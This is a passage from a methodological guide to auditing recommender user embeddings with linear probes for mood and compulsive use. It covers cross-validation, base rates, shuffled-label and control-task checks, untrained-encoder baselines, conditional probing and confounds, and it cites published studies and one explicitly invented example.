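This is *regularised* logistic regression. The penalty discourages the probe from putting large weights on chance patterns in the training set. Without standardisation, the penalty would fall hardest on entries with small values, which need large weights to have any effect. To choose λ, the auditor divides the training people into, say, five groups, fits the probe on four and tests it on the fifth. The auditor repeats this until each group has been the test group once, then picks the λ with the best average result. The auditor uses the real test set only once, at the end, because the best score from trying 20 values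 of λ on it would partly reflect luck.

Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sensor Data*, followed much the same procedure with data from Apple watches and phones. Without using any health labels, they trained a model on 162,000 people to turn a week of hourly measurements, such as step counts and heart rate, into one embedding. They then fitted penalised linear probes for dozens of health conditions and tested them on people left out of training for both the model and the probes. An auditor of a live recommender usually can't find users who were left out of the model's training, because the company has trained it on everyone. That doesn't leak the mood labels, which the company never had, but the probe may do worse on users who join later.

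The same researchers compared each probe with a simple linear model that used the averages and spreads of the raw measurements, along with age, sex and body mass index. The embedding did better on 39 of 47 questions about illnesses and medication, but the median gain in AUROC on those 39 was only 0.017. Most of what the embedding contained about these conditions was therefore also available from these simpler inputs.

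It helps to probe for something the embedding ought to contain before probing for mood. Erturk and colleagues tried to recover their model's inputs from its embeddings. The probe explained 94 per cent of the variation in resting heart rate and 85 per cent of the variation in watch step counts, but only 1 per cent for active energy burned and none for body mass index. The researchers suspect that the model discarded energy burned because heart rate carried much the same information. An auditor therefore can't assume that an embedding encodes the hour of the night just because the company feeds timestamps into the model.

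### When dimensions outnumber cases

Accuracy on the training set means nothing if the embedding has more entries than there are labelled users. Take 200 users and an embedding of 256 numbers. The probe has 257 adjustable values, the 256 weights and the constant b. To classify all 200 users correctly, it only has to satisfy 200 equations:

**w** · **u**ᵢ + b = tᵢ  for i = 1, …, 200

where tᵢ is 1 for users in a low mood and −1 for the others. With 257 unknowns, 200 linear equations generally have infinitely many solutions, whatever stands on the right-hand side. The auditor could assign the labels by tossing a coin and still reach a training accuracy of 100 per cent. The exceptions are special cases, such as two users who share an embedding but have different labels.

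Adding users helps only gradually. With 514 users, twice the number of adjustable values, a probe can still perfectly fit half of all the possible ways to label them. The penalty makes a perfect fit less likely, but training accuracy is still too high to be informative.

*Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias in Latent Factor Recommendation* (2023) reports a gap of this kind in probing a podcast recommender for users' gender. A linear classifier trained on 400 users classified 95.9 per cent of them correctly, but only 73.6 per cent of test users. One trained on a random sample of 12,000 users was right about 83 per cent of the time on both its training users and the test users. Overfitting probably explains only part of the gap, because the 400 users had the most stereotypically male or female vectors, which made them easier to classify than the test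 users.

### Telling people apart and telling one person's days apart

A probe can score well on the 60,000 answers by identifying people whose mood is usually low, or by identifying the evenings when a given person's mood is lower than usual. Only the second would show that a person's embedding changes with their mood.

Suppose 100 people each report their mood on ten evenings. Half are gloomy by temperament and report a low mood on eight evenings, while the other half do so on two. A probe that identifies the gloomy people perfectly but gives each person the same score every evening has an AUROC of 0.80 over all 1,000 answers. That looks impressive, but within any one person's answers the AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing.

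This confusion is common in research on mood monitoring. DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, found that about 77 per cent of the literature compared algorithms with baselines that ignored each patient's usual state. For some mood measures, guessing that every patient is at their own average can explain over 80 per cent of the variation in a population, but it cannot detect when a patient has got worse.

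To test for changes within a person, the auditor centres the data. Write **u**ₚₜ for person *p*'s vector on evening *t* and **ū**ₚ for the average of that person's vectors. The probe's score, apart from the constant, splits into two parts:

**w** · **u**ₚₜ = **w** · **ū**ₚ + **w** · (**u**ₚₜ − **ū**ₚ)

The term with **ū**ₚ reflects who the person is, and the rest reflects how this evening differs from their usual ones. The auditor fits the probe to the differences **u**ₚₜ − **ū**ₚ alone, and labels an evening 1 if the person's answer that evening is in the lowest fifth of all their answers. The auditor then computes the AUROC separately for each person in the test set, over that person's evenings, and averages the results.

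Subtracting **ū**ₚ shifts all of one person's scores by the same amount, so it doesn't change the order of their evenings. But during fitting, it stops the weights from adapting to differences between people. To test whether a platform could detect the mood on the night itself, an auditor should average only over earlier evenings, because the later ones haven't happened yet.

Another method avoids centring altogether. In Göpfert, Haig and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems*, the problem concerned films: two people may agree on which of two films is more violent but disagree on whether either deserves the tag "violent". The researchers therefore fitted weights to pairs of films that the same person had tagged. For moods, the auditor would pair each bad evening *s* with each good evening *t* of the same person and minimise

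Σ log(1 + exp(−**w** · (**u**ₚₛ − **u**ₚₜ)))

plus the penalty. The person's average cancels out in the difference. This also deals with the fact that people use mood scales differently, since one person's 3 out of 5 may be another's 2.

Pairs of this kind also yield a *state direction*, the direction in embedding space along which people in a low mood differ from the same people at other times. The simplest way to estimate it is to subtract each person's average vector on good evenings from their average vector on bad ones, then average the differences over people. How the auditor forms the pairs matters. When the podcast researchers paired men and women at random and extracted the main direction of difference, the result failed one of their three checks against random vectors, and they advised against using it. Mood offers natural pairs that gender does not, because almost everyone has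 both good and bad evenings.

Moods also persist, which can inflate a within-person score. *Mobile Phone-Based Unobtrusive Ecological Momentary Assessment of Day-to-Day Mood* describes two simple predictions that need no phone data, the person's average mood and a regression on their mood over the previous two days. If a probe does no better than the regression, it may be detecting a long stretch of low mood rather than how the person feels on a particular night.

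Results that researchers describe as within-person can still mix differences between people with changes within a person. Erturk and colleagues class detecting respiratory infections from a week's embedding as a within-person task, and report an AUROC of 0.75, against 0.63 for the simple alternative. Their data include 8,585 people who reported an infection and about 83,000 who never did, and every week from the second group counts as healthy. Part of the score may therefore reflect which people tend to report infections.

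### What a flag means for one user

AUROC doesn't depend on how common a state is, which makes it convenient for comparing probes. But it doesn't measure the probe's *precision*, the share of flagged users who are actually in that state, which depends heavily on the base rate.

Suppose 2,000 of a platform's 100,000 users are in the state. The probe has a *sensitivity* of 70 per cent, meaning it flags 70 per cent of those 2,000, and a *specificity* of 80 per cent, meaning it leaves 80 per cent of the others unflagged.

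| | In the state | Not in the state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,400 | 19,600 | 21,000 |
| Not flagged | 600 | 78,400 | 79,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The precision is 1,400 out of 21,000, or 6.7 per cent. More than nine in ten flags are wrong, because 20 per cent of a very large group is far more people than 70 per cent of a small one. In general, with base rate π,

precision = π × sensitivity / [π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)]

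This probe would be adequate by the standards of the field. Its AUROC is about 0.83 if the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width. In a study with equal numbers of people in and out of the state, 78 per cent of its flags would be correct. A published precision is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate. For half the flags among the 100,000 users to be correct at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to rise to 98.6 per cent.

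The flags are still informative about the population. A flagged user is almost nine times as likely to be in the state as an unflagged one (6.7 against 0.8 per cent), so the embedding encodes something related to it. An auditor could compare what the feed shows the two groups on average. But a flag is weak evidence about any individual. A company that messaged all 21,000 flagged users to say they seemed depressed would be wrong about 19,600 of them.

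Even estimates for the whole population need care. With these error rates, the probe flags a share of users equal to 0.2 + 0.5π, where π is the share who are in the state. A rise in flagged users from 21 to 22 per cent would suggest that the state had become twice as common, going from 2 to 4 per cent of users. But a fall in specificity from 80 to 79 per cent would produce almost the same rise even if nobody's mood had changed.

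The auditor should report an interval for both AUROC and precision, usually computed with the *bootstrap*. The auditor draws 400 people at random from the 400 in the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, and recomputes the score. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the scores form the interval. The auditor should draw people rather than answers, because answers from the same person are not independent.

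The interval's width depends largely on the number of positive cases. With 50 problem gamblers among 5,000 adults, an AUROC of 0.70 has an interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.78. Erturk and colleagues' probe for heart failure had an interval of 0.78 to 0.84 among 21,749 white participants, but 0.54 to 0.99 among 1,702 Asian participants, of whom about seven had heart failure. An auditor checking whether a probe works equally well for teenagers, or for speakers of a minority language, will often get similarly wide intervals.

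### Private facts in recommender embeddings

Privacy researchers call this kind of experiment *attribute inference*. An attacker who knows a private fact about some users trains a classifier on their embeddings and applies it to everyone else. *Encoded but Exposed* (Beková and Alves, 2026) cites several studies in which this method recovered private attributes from recommenders' user embeddings.

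The podcast study is the closest published template for an audit, because it used a linear classifier on the user vectors of a production-level system. The researchers sampled 9,500 women and 9,500 men in the United States. When the recommender had received gender as an input, the classifier was right for 99.3 per cent of test users, which shows little more than that the vectors retained the input. When they retrained the recommender without gender, the classifier was still right for about 82 per cent, against 50 per cent for guessing, so users' listening history was enough to restore most of the information.

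The podcasts' own vectors showed the same pattern. Sports podcasts were closer to men's vectors and true-crime podcasts were closer to women's, and removing gender from the inputs weakened these associations by only about a fifth. So the vectors of real items align with the direction that separates users by gender, but nobody has yet checked whether the same is true for a mood.

*UP5* (Hua, Ge and colleagues, 2023) reports how well classifiers recovered personal facts from four standard recommenders trained on a public film-rating dataset. Two of these, PMF and SimpleX, match a single user vector with item vectors. The other two, SASRec and BERT4Rec, process the user's history as a sequence.

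| Recommender | Gender (AUROC) | Age group (AUROC) | Occupation (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMF | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| SimpleX | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| BERT4Rec | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| SASRec | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

How much a user embedding reveals depends on the products as well as the model. PMF embeddings trained on insurance purchases predicted marital status with an AUROC of 0.71 but gender with only 0.52, possibly because couples and single people buy different policies while men and women buy similar ones. Likewise, a music service's embeddings may reveal more about mood than a hardware shop's.

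The researchers also tested P5, a recommender built on a language model. When they asked it in words for a user's gender, its answers were no better than guessing (AUROC 0.50). A classifier trained on P5's internal vectors for the same kind of user reached 0.75. The classifier was a seven-layer network, so a linear probe might do worse, but the contrast shows that questioning a system in words is a poor substitute for measuring its vectors.

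A recommender's output can also reveal private facts about its users. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists*, inferred users' attributes from their recommendation lists and reported accuracies of 65 and 76 per cent.

Göpfert and colleagues did the equivalent for items. They took film vectors from a recommender trained only on ratings and fitted a regularised logistic regression for each of 164 tags, such as "funny" or "atmospheric". They call the resulting weights *concept activation vectors*, a term from earlier work on image classifiers. With 50 numbers per film, the logistic version classified 73 per cent of test cases correctly on average, and the version based on pairs ordered 80 per cent of pairs correctly. Both figures rose by nearly two percentage points when the researchers used hidden layers of a neural recommender instead of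 simple embeddings, so an auditor should probe the user tower's hidden layers as well as its output.

The working hypothesis behind these probes was that a recommender learns to represent a tag if the tag helps explain many users' preferences. If the same holds for states, low mood is a better candidate than acute crisis, because it is common enough to affect the model's average error. Gender, age and taste in films are better candidates than either, because they stay the same for years and leave traces in thousands of interactions. The probes' success therefore shows that recommenders encode facts they were never given, but it doesn't establish that they encode states lasting only a night.

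### Mental health in other kinds of user vectors

In *Quantifying Mental Health from Social Media with Neural User Embeddings*, Amir, Coppersmith and colleagues (2017) made an early attempt to find signs of mental health conditions in user embeddings. They studied 327 Twitter users who had publicly reported a diagnosis of depression, 246 who had reported one of post-traumatic stress disorder, and an equal number of other users matched by age and gender. For each user, they trained a vector of 400 numbers to predict the words in up to 3,000 of that user's tweets.

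They first ranked users by the similarity of their vectors, to see whether people with the same condition were close together. The AUROC was 0.57 to 0.59, slightly better than chance. They then trained classifiers to distinguish the groups. Logistic regression on the embeddings did worse than logistic regression on a list of which words each person had used, partly because people with these conditions often tweet about them. A model that first compressed the embeddings to between 10 and 25 numbers chosen for the task did best, so the embeddings contained information that the standard linear probe had not fully recovered. The labels are diagnoses, so the study does not test whether a vector changes from day to day.

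Soni, Chitale and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations*, came closer to measuring states. In one dataset, 120 US service workers wrote short essays about how they were feeling and rated how positive or negative their mood was, up to three times a day over several two-week periods, for a total of 10,090 essays. The researchers passed the essays through frozen language models and fitted penalised linear regressions to the hidden states, with no person's essays in both the training and test data. The predictions correlated with the mood ratings at 0.52 to 0.65 for single essays and 0.59 to 0.77 for each person's average, depending on the model and the choice of vector. In a second dataset, of essays by 180 people about news stories, the correlations for distress were 0.40 to 0.70 for single essays and 0.39 to 0.68 for averages.

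Those results are strong, but the essays in the main dataset describe the feelings that the probe predicts, and clicks and plays are far less explicit. The correlations for single essays also pool everyone's essays, so they partly reflect differences between people.

Some of the language models keep a separate vector for the author and update it as they process more of that person's writing, much as a sequence recommender updates its user representation. In the version where the researchers could read this vector after every essay, it was a weaker source of information about the author's current state than the average of the essay's word vectors. The author vector correlated with momentary mood at 0.52 and with distress at 0.40, while the average reached 0.63 for both.

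### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no published study appears to probe a recommender's own user embedding for mood, compulsive use or acute crisis, though companies may have run such tests internally. Most published work on mood and recommenders takes a different approach. The systems in *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems*, for example, are designed to use moods and emotions, so studying them doesn't show whether an ordinary recommender encodes these without being designed to.

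The closest work on depression uses the 541 Last.fm listeners whose distress scores Surana and colleagues collected. In *Multimodal Fusion Based Attentive Networks for Sequential Music Recommendation*, Vaswani, Agrawal and Alluri (2021) trained one copy of a song recommender on the 142 listeners at risk of depression and another on the 193 at no risk. The listener's next song was among the top ten predictions 32.5 per cent of the time for the at-risk group and 28.5 per cent for the no-risk group. The researchers attribute the difference to more repetitive listening by people at risk. This suggests that distress shows up in the listening behaviour a recommender trains on, but they didn't test whether the embeddings of a single recommender trained on all the listeners separate the two groups.

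*Detecting Individuals with Depressive Disorder from Personal Google Search and YouTube History* (2020) reports that vectors built from students' searches and YouTube viewing could distinguish those with a depressive disorder from those without. The researchers built these vectors themselves from the timing and topics of the activity, so YouTube's own embeddings might contain more or less information about depression.

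For compulsive use, *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) fits an economic addiction model to viewing sessions to estimate how strong each user's habit is and how long it lasts. Those estimates come from the viewing log, so using them as probe labels would be circular.

Data from wearable devices give a rough idea of how well behaviour without words predicts mood. *OpenMHC* (2026) compares models of such data, and the best of eight methods reached a rank correlation of only 0.16 with how depressed people said they felt, and 0.21 with how happy. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.16 amounts to an AUROC of about 0.58 for picking out the most depressed fifth of answers. A recommender's embedding might do better, because a feed records what holds a person's attention and a watch does not, but an auditor should plan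 for a signal this weak. A study needs more than 100 independent positive cases to have a good chance of distinguishing an AUROC of 0.58 from guessing. A few hundred volunteers can supply that many cases of low mood, but not of acute crisis.

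## Ruling out other explanations for the score

Suppose a probe for low mood reaches an AUROC of 0.74 on people outside its training data. If there were few cases, the score could still be luck. An untrained encoder might also score just as well, because the inputs themselves predict mood. Or the probe may be detecting something correlated with low mood, such as age or a liking for sad songs. The auditor needs several controls, because one that rules out luck usually can't rule out the other explanations.

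### Shuffled labels and control tasks

To test for luck, the auditor shuffles the mood labels among the answers and repeats the whole procedure, from choosing λ to the final test. The shuffled labels have no connection to the embeddings, so the AUROC should be close to 0.5. After 1,000 shuffles, the auditor computes

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / 1,001

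A small p makes luck an unlikely explanation. If the shuffled scores average well above 0.5, the procedure contains a mistake, such as choosing λ on the test set.

Shuffling each person's labels among that person's own evenings preserves how often each person is low, so a probe can still score well by identifying gloomy people. If the probe scores 0.72 over all answers with these shuffled labels and 0.74 with the real ones, it is mostly detecting a trait. Moods also last for days, and shuffling the labels freely breaks up these runs, which makes the p-value too small. To keep the runs intact, the auditor can shift each person's whole series of answers by a random number of evenings, moving those that fall off the end to the start.

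*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) describes a similar problem in probing a language model for options it had not chosen. Guessing seemed to give a 25 per cent chance of getting both cases in a matched pair right, but simulations showed that some guessing strategies could reach 50 per cent because the two guesses in a pair were not independent.

A *control task* tests something else, the probe's ability to memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed a language model's word vectors for parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn this only by recognising each word and memorising its label. (*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes a looser version that simply gives the inputs random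 labels.) They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Their linear probe was right 97.2 per cent of the time on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network could learn arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the word vectors.

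The equivalent control for user embeddings gives each person a random label that stays the same every evening. If the probe is tested only on people it wasn't trained on, it can't have memorised their labels, so it should score 0.5. A higher score suggests that some people are in both the training and test sets. This control is essential when a study is too small to set people aside and instead tests on later evenings from the same people, because a person is easy to identify from their embedding.

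Some researchers have criticised control tasks. The method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, which would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this discrepancy to the assumption that vectors contain no information about random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task would purely memorise, so the task has little in common with natural language. Instead of selectivity, *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures the number of bits needed to transmit both the probe and the labels to someone who already has the vectors, which is higher when the probe has to memorise.

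None of these methods can separate mood from things that go along with it. Shuffling the labels breaks the embedding's link to mood, but also its links to age, taste or bedtime.

### An untrained encoder

The next control is a copy of the user tower with random weights. The auditor runs the same histories through it and fits a new probe to the output. Because the copy is untrained, this probe's score comes from the inputs and the architecture.

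Two probes can get nearly equal scores for different reasons. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.3 per cent accuracy from an untrained network and 96.6 per cent from the second layer of the trained one. Selectivity was 20.6 points for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

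This control makes sense only for encoders that compute the vector from the user's history. A random row in an embedding table is unrelated to its user, so it would score about 0.5. The auditor also has to decide whether to randomise the item vectors. Hewitt and Liang gave their untrained network trained word vectors, so comparing it with the trained network isolated what the layers above the word vectors had learned. An auditor could run the control once with trained item vectors and once with everything random, averaging each version over several random draws.

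The penalty λ also needs to be tuned separately for the untrained encoder. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) probed a vision model for the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes. With a fixed penalty, the probe on an untrained copy explained 33 per cent of the variation in position. With a tuned penalty, it explained 66 per cent, against 91 per cent for the trained model. The untrained features varied much less than the trained ones, so the fixed penalty had lowered the untrained copy's score and exaggerated the benefit of training.

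### Why random features permit a linear readout

The same paper explains why untrained encoders do so well. Let *x* be a user's history and *z*(*x*) a quantity that depends on it. A network with random weights computes many random functions of the history, ψ₁(*x*), ψ₂(*x*) and so on up to ψ_d(*x*). Suppose *z* equals a weighted average over all the functions such a network could produce, with weight β for each function. Then

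ẑ(*x*) = (1/d) Σᵢ βᵢ ψᵢ(*x*)

is a sample average that approximates *z*, and its expected squared error is at most K²R²/d, where K limits the size of the functions and R² limits the average squared weight. This ẑ is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, which is exactly what a linear probe computes. The longer the vector, the smaller the error, even though no training has taken place. But a random network can't recover a mood that left no trace in the history, and a real probe has to estimate the weights from limited data.

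A linear probe can therefore succeed on two very different kinds of representation. The probed factors may account for most of the variation in the vectors, which Kutluozen and colleagues call a *linear world model*, or they may account for only a small part of it. The researchers propose three diagnostics to tell these cases apart, where **f** is the vector and **z** is the list of factors.

*Reverse predictivity* runs the probe backwards and predicts the vector from the factors:

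R²_rev = 1 − E‖**f** − W**z** − **μ**‖² / E‖**f** − E**f**‖²

W and **μ** are the matrix and constant that give the best prediction, and E is the average over inputs. The result is the share of the vector's variance that the factors explain linearly. It can't exceed a ceiling

C = (e₁ + … + e_r) / (e₁ + … + e_d)

where r is the number of independent factors and the e's are the variances along the vector's *principal components*, the directions in which it varies most, in descending order.

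*Spectral concentration* measures whether the factors explain the leading components. The auditor takes the first r components, c₁ to c_r, and averages the share of each one's variance that the factors explain:

SC = (1/r) Σᵢ R²(cᵢ predicted from **z**)

*Out-of-distribution generalisation* fits an ordinary probe ẑ_A under one condition, A, and tests it under another, B:

R²_OOD = 1 − E_B‖**z** − ẑ_A‖² / E_B‖**z** − E_B**z**‖²

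The researchers tried all three diagnostics in a simulation where they knew the truth. They drew random points in a square, converted each point's two coordinates into 256 random waves, and passed these through a small neural network. For the third diagnostic, they fitted a probe near the centre of the square and tested it further out. The results below are for vectors of 1,024 numbers.

| Network | Ordinary probe (R²) | Reverse predictivity | Spectral concentration | Out of distribution (R²) |
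|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, with a penalty on large weights | 1.00 | 0.99 | close to 1 | 1.00 |
| Trained, no penalty | 1.00 | 0.78 | close to 1 | 1.00 |
| Untrained | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

The ordinary probe could not distinguish the three networks, and its score on the untrained one was already near 1 with vectors of about 100 numbers. Reverse predictivity separated the three clearly. The other two diagnostics separated trained from untrained networks well at small and moderate sizes, but less well at this size.

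The rest of the paper reports mixed results for vision models. In the drawn scenes, positions explained 18 per cent of the variance of the main model's vectors, against 2 per cent for an untrained copy. In one of the two drawing styles, the explained variance was 35 per cent of the ceiling for the main model and 5 per cent for the untrained copy. When the researchers applied probes from one drawing style to the other, the correlation with the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the main model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained copy.

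The argument about random features applies to recommenders too, but reverse predictivity needs a different reading there. For a yes-or-no label with base rate π, it reduces to

R²_rev = π(1 − π)‖**Δ**‖² / total variance of **u**

where **Δ** is the difference between the average vectors of the two groups. Take 128 uncorrelated standardised entries, a base rate of 20 per cent and a probe with an AUROC of 0.74. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, ‖**Δ**‖² is about 0.83, and reverse predictivity is about 0.1 per cent. Nobody should expect more, because a user embedding mainly represents what people like. A low value therefore doesn't count against mood being encoded, only against its being one of the main things the vector represents. The researchers themselves warn that their variance-based measures underrate faint directions. Testing the probe under new conditions is the most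 useful of the three for an auditor, particularly for separating mood from taste.

### Plain counts and conditional probing

An auditor should also fit a probe to a few simple measures from the log, such as minutes of use after midnight, session length, number of visits and share of items skipped. If these predict mood as well as the embedding does, there is no need to assume the recommender has learned anything subtle about feelings. The embedding still encodes mood, because a probe can predict mood from it, but it may do so simply by reflecting how late people stay up.

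A strong simple baseline can overturn a result that has passed a shuffle test. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?*, audited recommenders that learn how much each user cares about different kinds of content, such as a video's images, text or music. In one version, swapping users' learned weights with those of equally active users lowered ranking accuracy by 4.64 percentage points, so the weights seemed to capture something personal. But accuracy was 0.69 points higher with a single set of weights for everybody than with the personal ones. The model had computed the personal weights from the user's main embedding, so swapping them disrupted more than a preference for pictures or sound. When the weights had a separate embedding, swapping them lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points.

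However, subtracting the counts' score from the embedding's score can mislead. Suppose the counts detect bad evenings when people stay up late, with an AUROC of 0.68, and the embedding detects only other kinds of bad evenings, with an AUROC of 0.60. The difference is −0.08, which makes the embedding look useless. But if the two scores are independent and follow bell curves, a probe that uses both reaches about 0.70, compared with 0.68 for the counts alone.

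Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the baseline to both probes. With **c** for the counts, **u** for the embedding and **0** for a vector of zeros,

gain = Perf([**c**; **u**]) − Perf([**c**; **0**])

Perf is any measure of performance on the test set. In the example, the gain in AUROC is 0.02. If Perf is negative cross-entropy in bits, the gain estimates how much more uncertainty about the mood a linear probe can remove when it has the embedding as well as the counts.

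### An invented example

The following scores are invented. Suppose an auditor fits four probes for low mood and tests them on the same 400 people, comparing each person's evenings only with that person's other evenings.

| Input to the probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Counts | 0.68 |
| Untrained encoder | 0.71 |
| Trained embedding | 0.74 |
| Trained embedding and counts | 0.75 |

The score of 0.68 shows that simple habits such as staying up late already predict mood to some extent. The untrained encoder scores 0.03 higher, perhaps because it preserves which items people chose and in what order, which the counts leave out. The trained embedding beats guessing by 0.24, but 0.21 of that can be matched without any training.

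Only the increase from 0.71 to 0.74 supports a claim about training. The auditor checks this increase by bootstrapping the difference between the two scores. If the confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.05, training probably made mood a little easier to predict, but saying that the recommender learned to detect low mood would greatly overstate this result.

Adding the embedding to the counts raises the score from 0.68 to 0.75. This conditional gain shows that the embedding contains information about mood that these counts lack. It isn't evidence about training, because the untrained encoder might add nearly as much to the counts. The auditor should check this with a fifth probe that combines the untrained encoder with the counts. Adding the counts to the embedding raises the score only from 0.74 to 0.75, so the embedding already contains most of their information about mood. None of the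 four scores rules out that the probe is detecting sad songs.

### Matching people on age and activity

A probe can score well by detecting any trait that is more common among people in a bad state. Suppose half of a platform's users are under 25, and 30 per cent of them are in a low mood, compared with 10 per cent of older users. A probe that detects only age would then have an AUROC of 0.66. This is a realistic worry, because the film recommenders that Hua and colleagues tested did encode age.

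Comparing evenings of the same person removes this problem, since a person's age barely changes in a month. But labels for compulsive use often come from a questionnaire that each person fills in only once, so the auditor can instead match each problem gambler with someone else of the same age group, gender, country and level of activity. The score is then the share of pairs in which the problem gambler gets the higher probe score, and a probe that detects only age falls to 50 per cent. Zheng and colleagues similarly swapped weights only between users in the same tenth of the activity range.

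Matching can also remove what the auditor is looking for. If compulsive gamblers bet more often because they are compulsive, comparing them only with people who bet equally often hides much of the compulsion's effect. Matching on activity from before the problem began is better, though people rarely know when it began. Matching on too many traits also leaves few pairs, so an auditor with 50 cases may have to match on only two or three traits.

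### Taste and state

Playing sad songs doesn't mean a user is sad. Someone may play mournful folk music every evening while cooking for friends, and a person in distress may watch football highlights instead. Sad songs have a similar effect on a user embedding whether the user plays them because of a breakup, a lifelong taste or a friend's playlist, or because the recommender put them in the feed. The recommender may not need to distinguish these causes to predict what the user will play next.

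Subtracting each person's average vector removes their lasting taste but not the effect of short-term changes in what they play. If a favourite band releases a gloomy album, the fan's vector moves towards sad songs for a week. The link between listening and distress is also weak. In the Last.fm study by Surana, Goyal and colleagues, sadness tags were only slightly more common in the listening of people at risk, so a probe that relied on them would flag many listeners who are not at risk.

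If the probe detects a taste for sad music instead of low mood, a company that offered help to everyone the probe flagged would mostly annoy people who like sad songs. And if the auditor later shifted embeddings along the supposed mood direction to test the ranking, more sad songs would appear simply because the direction represents a taste for them.

*CG-Probes* (Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues, 2026), a study of cancer patients' questions, probed text embeddings of Czech search queries for medical urgency, distress and topic sensitivity. Questions about liver metastases differ from questions about parking on all three, so a careless probe could easily learn the topic instead. To prevent this for urgency and distress, the researchers paired most of the serious queries with calm ones on the same topic and averaged the differences between their embeddings. They also tested the probes on topics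 that were not in the training data.

Comparing queries that differed in distress but shared a topic largely separated the two for the distress probe. Changing the level of distress moved the probe's score 6.2 times as much as rewording the query did, and topic explained 22 per cent of the variance in scores. The sensitivity probe had no such pairs, and the researchers compared most of its sensitive queries with an average of administrative ones. Topic explained 81 per cent of the variance in its scores, and they concluded that it had learned to tell clinical from administrative questions. Yet this probe had passed the shuffled-label test, in which performance should fall to chance. The distress result is also limited because about 97 per cent of the suicidal queries in the evaluation pool were synthetic.

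An auditor of a music app can look for similar pairs, evenings on which the same person played much the same songs in different moods. Comparing these with evenings of similar mood but different songs gives a ratio:

ratio = average change in score when only the mood differs / average change in score when only the songs differ

A value well below 1 suggests that the probe mostly detects songs. If there are too few natural pairs, the auditor can ask 200 volunteers to use the same playlist every evening for two weeks. The volunteers can skip, repeat and pause, so a probe that still separates their good and bad evenings must be detecting how or when they listened.

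Language models allow a cleaner version of this experiment, because researchers can change a model's preferences by instruction. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes a probe that predicts which tasks a model prefers. The researchers gave the model new instructions, such as to hate cheese, and measured its preferences again. The new preferences correlated at only 0.11 with the old ones, but the probe's scores, computed from activations under the new instructions, correlated at 0.63 with the new preferences. If the probe had only learned to recognise types of task, its scores would have stayed close to the old preferences. The probe did fail when the model played a sadist, with a correlation of −0.16. An auditor can't instruct volunteers to be miserable, so a study of mood has to wait for low moods to occur naturally.

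An auditor could also test the probe on different content, by training it on evenings when people mostly played music and testing it on evenings when they watched comedy or recipes. A probe that depends on sad songs should then drop to about 0.5. In this kind of test, the preference probe reached a correlation of 0.82 on topics left out of training, compared with 0.86 on familiar ones. A baseline that used only embeddings of the task text reached 0.35 on unfamiliar topics. In a related paper, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), a probe's lead over a stronger text baseline was also larger on unfamiliar topics.

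Even a sound probe normally scores somewhat lower on data unlike its training data. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained probes to predict which of a language model's hidden states would lead it to a correct answer. For one model, the average AUROC was 0.84 on the task a probe was trained for, 0.71 on other tasks of the same type and 0.65 on tasks of different types. A mood probe whose score falls from 0.74 to 0.62 on recipe evenings may therefore be detecting something real that shows partly in the choice of music.

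Training the probe on data without the obvious clue also helps. In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) probed language models for eight emotions, using texts containing emotion words such as "devastated" and short scenes containing none. Probes trained on the texts with emotion words had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.94 on the scenes, while probes trained on the scenes reached 0.92 to 0.96 on the texts with emotion words. By analogy, an auditor could train a mood probe only on evenings when the person played no sad songs, then test it on ordinary evenings.

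Keeman also checked that a probe for emotional content wasn't just responding to vivid writing. The probe gave the emotional scenes an average probability of 0.999, compared with 0.04 for equally detailed neutral stories. A similar check for the person scrolling at 3 a.m. is to test the probe on people who are awake for other reasons, such as nurses on a night shift or parents feeding a baby. If they score as high as heartbroken users, the probe is detecting wakefulness rather than heartbreak.

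### When the score is low

An embedding may still encode the state even if a probe does no better than guessing. Sion calls this an asymmetry between detection and absence, because a failure is evidence only about what that probe could find in that dataset. In the final version of Sion's experiment, the probe passed its positive controls but was right only 52.1 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 50, and Sion did not conclude that the information was absent.

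Weak labels are the first thing to check. Suppose a share *a* of the people labelled positive are really in the state, and so are a share *b* of those labelled negative. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the probe's score, then

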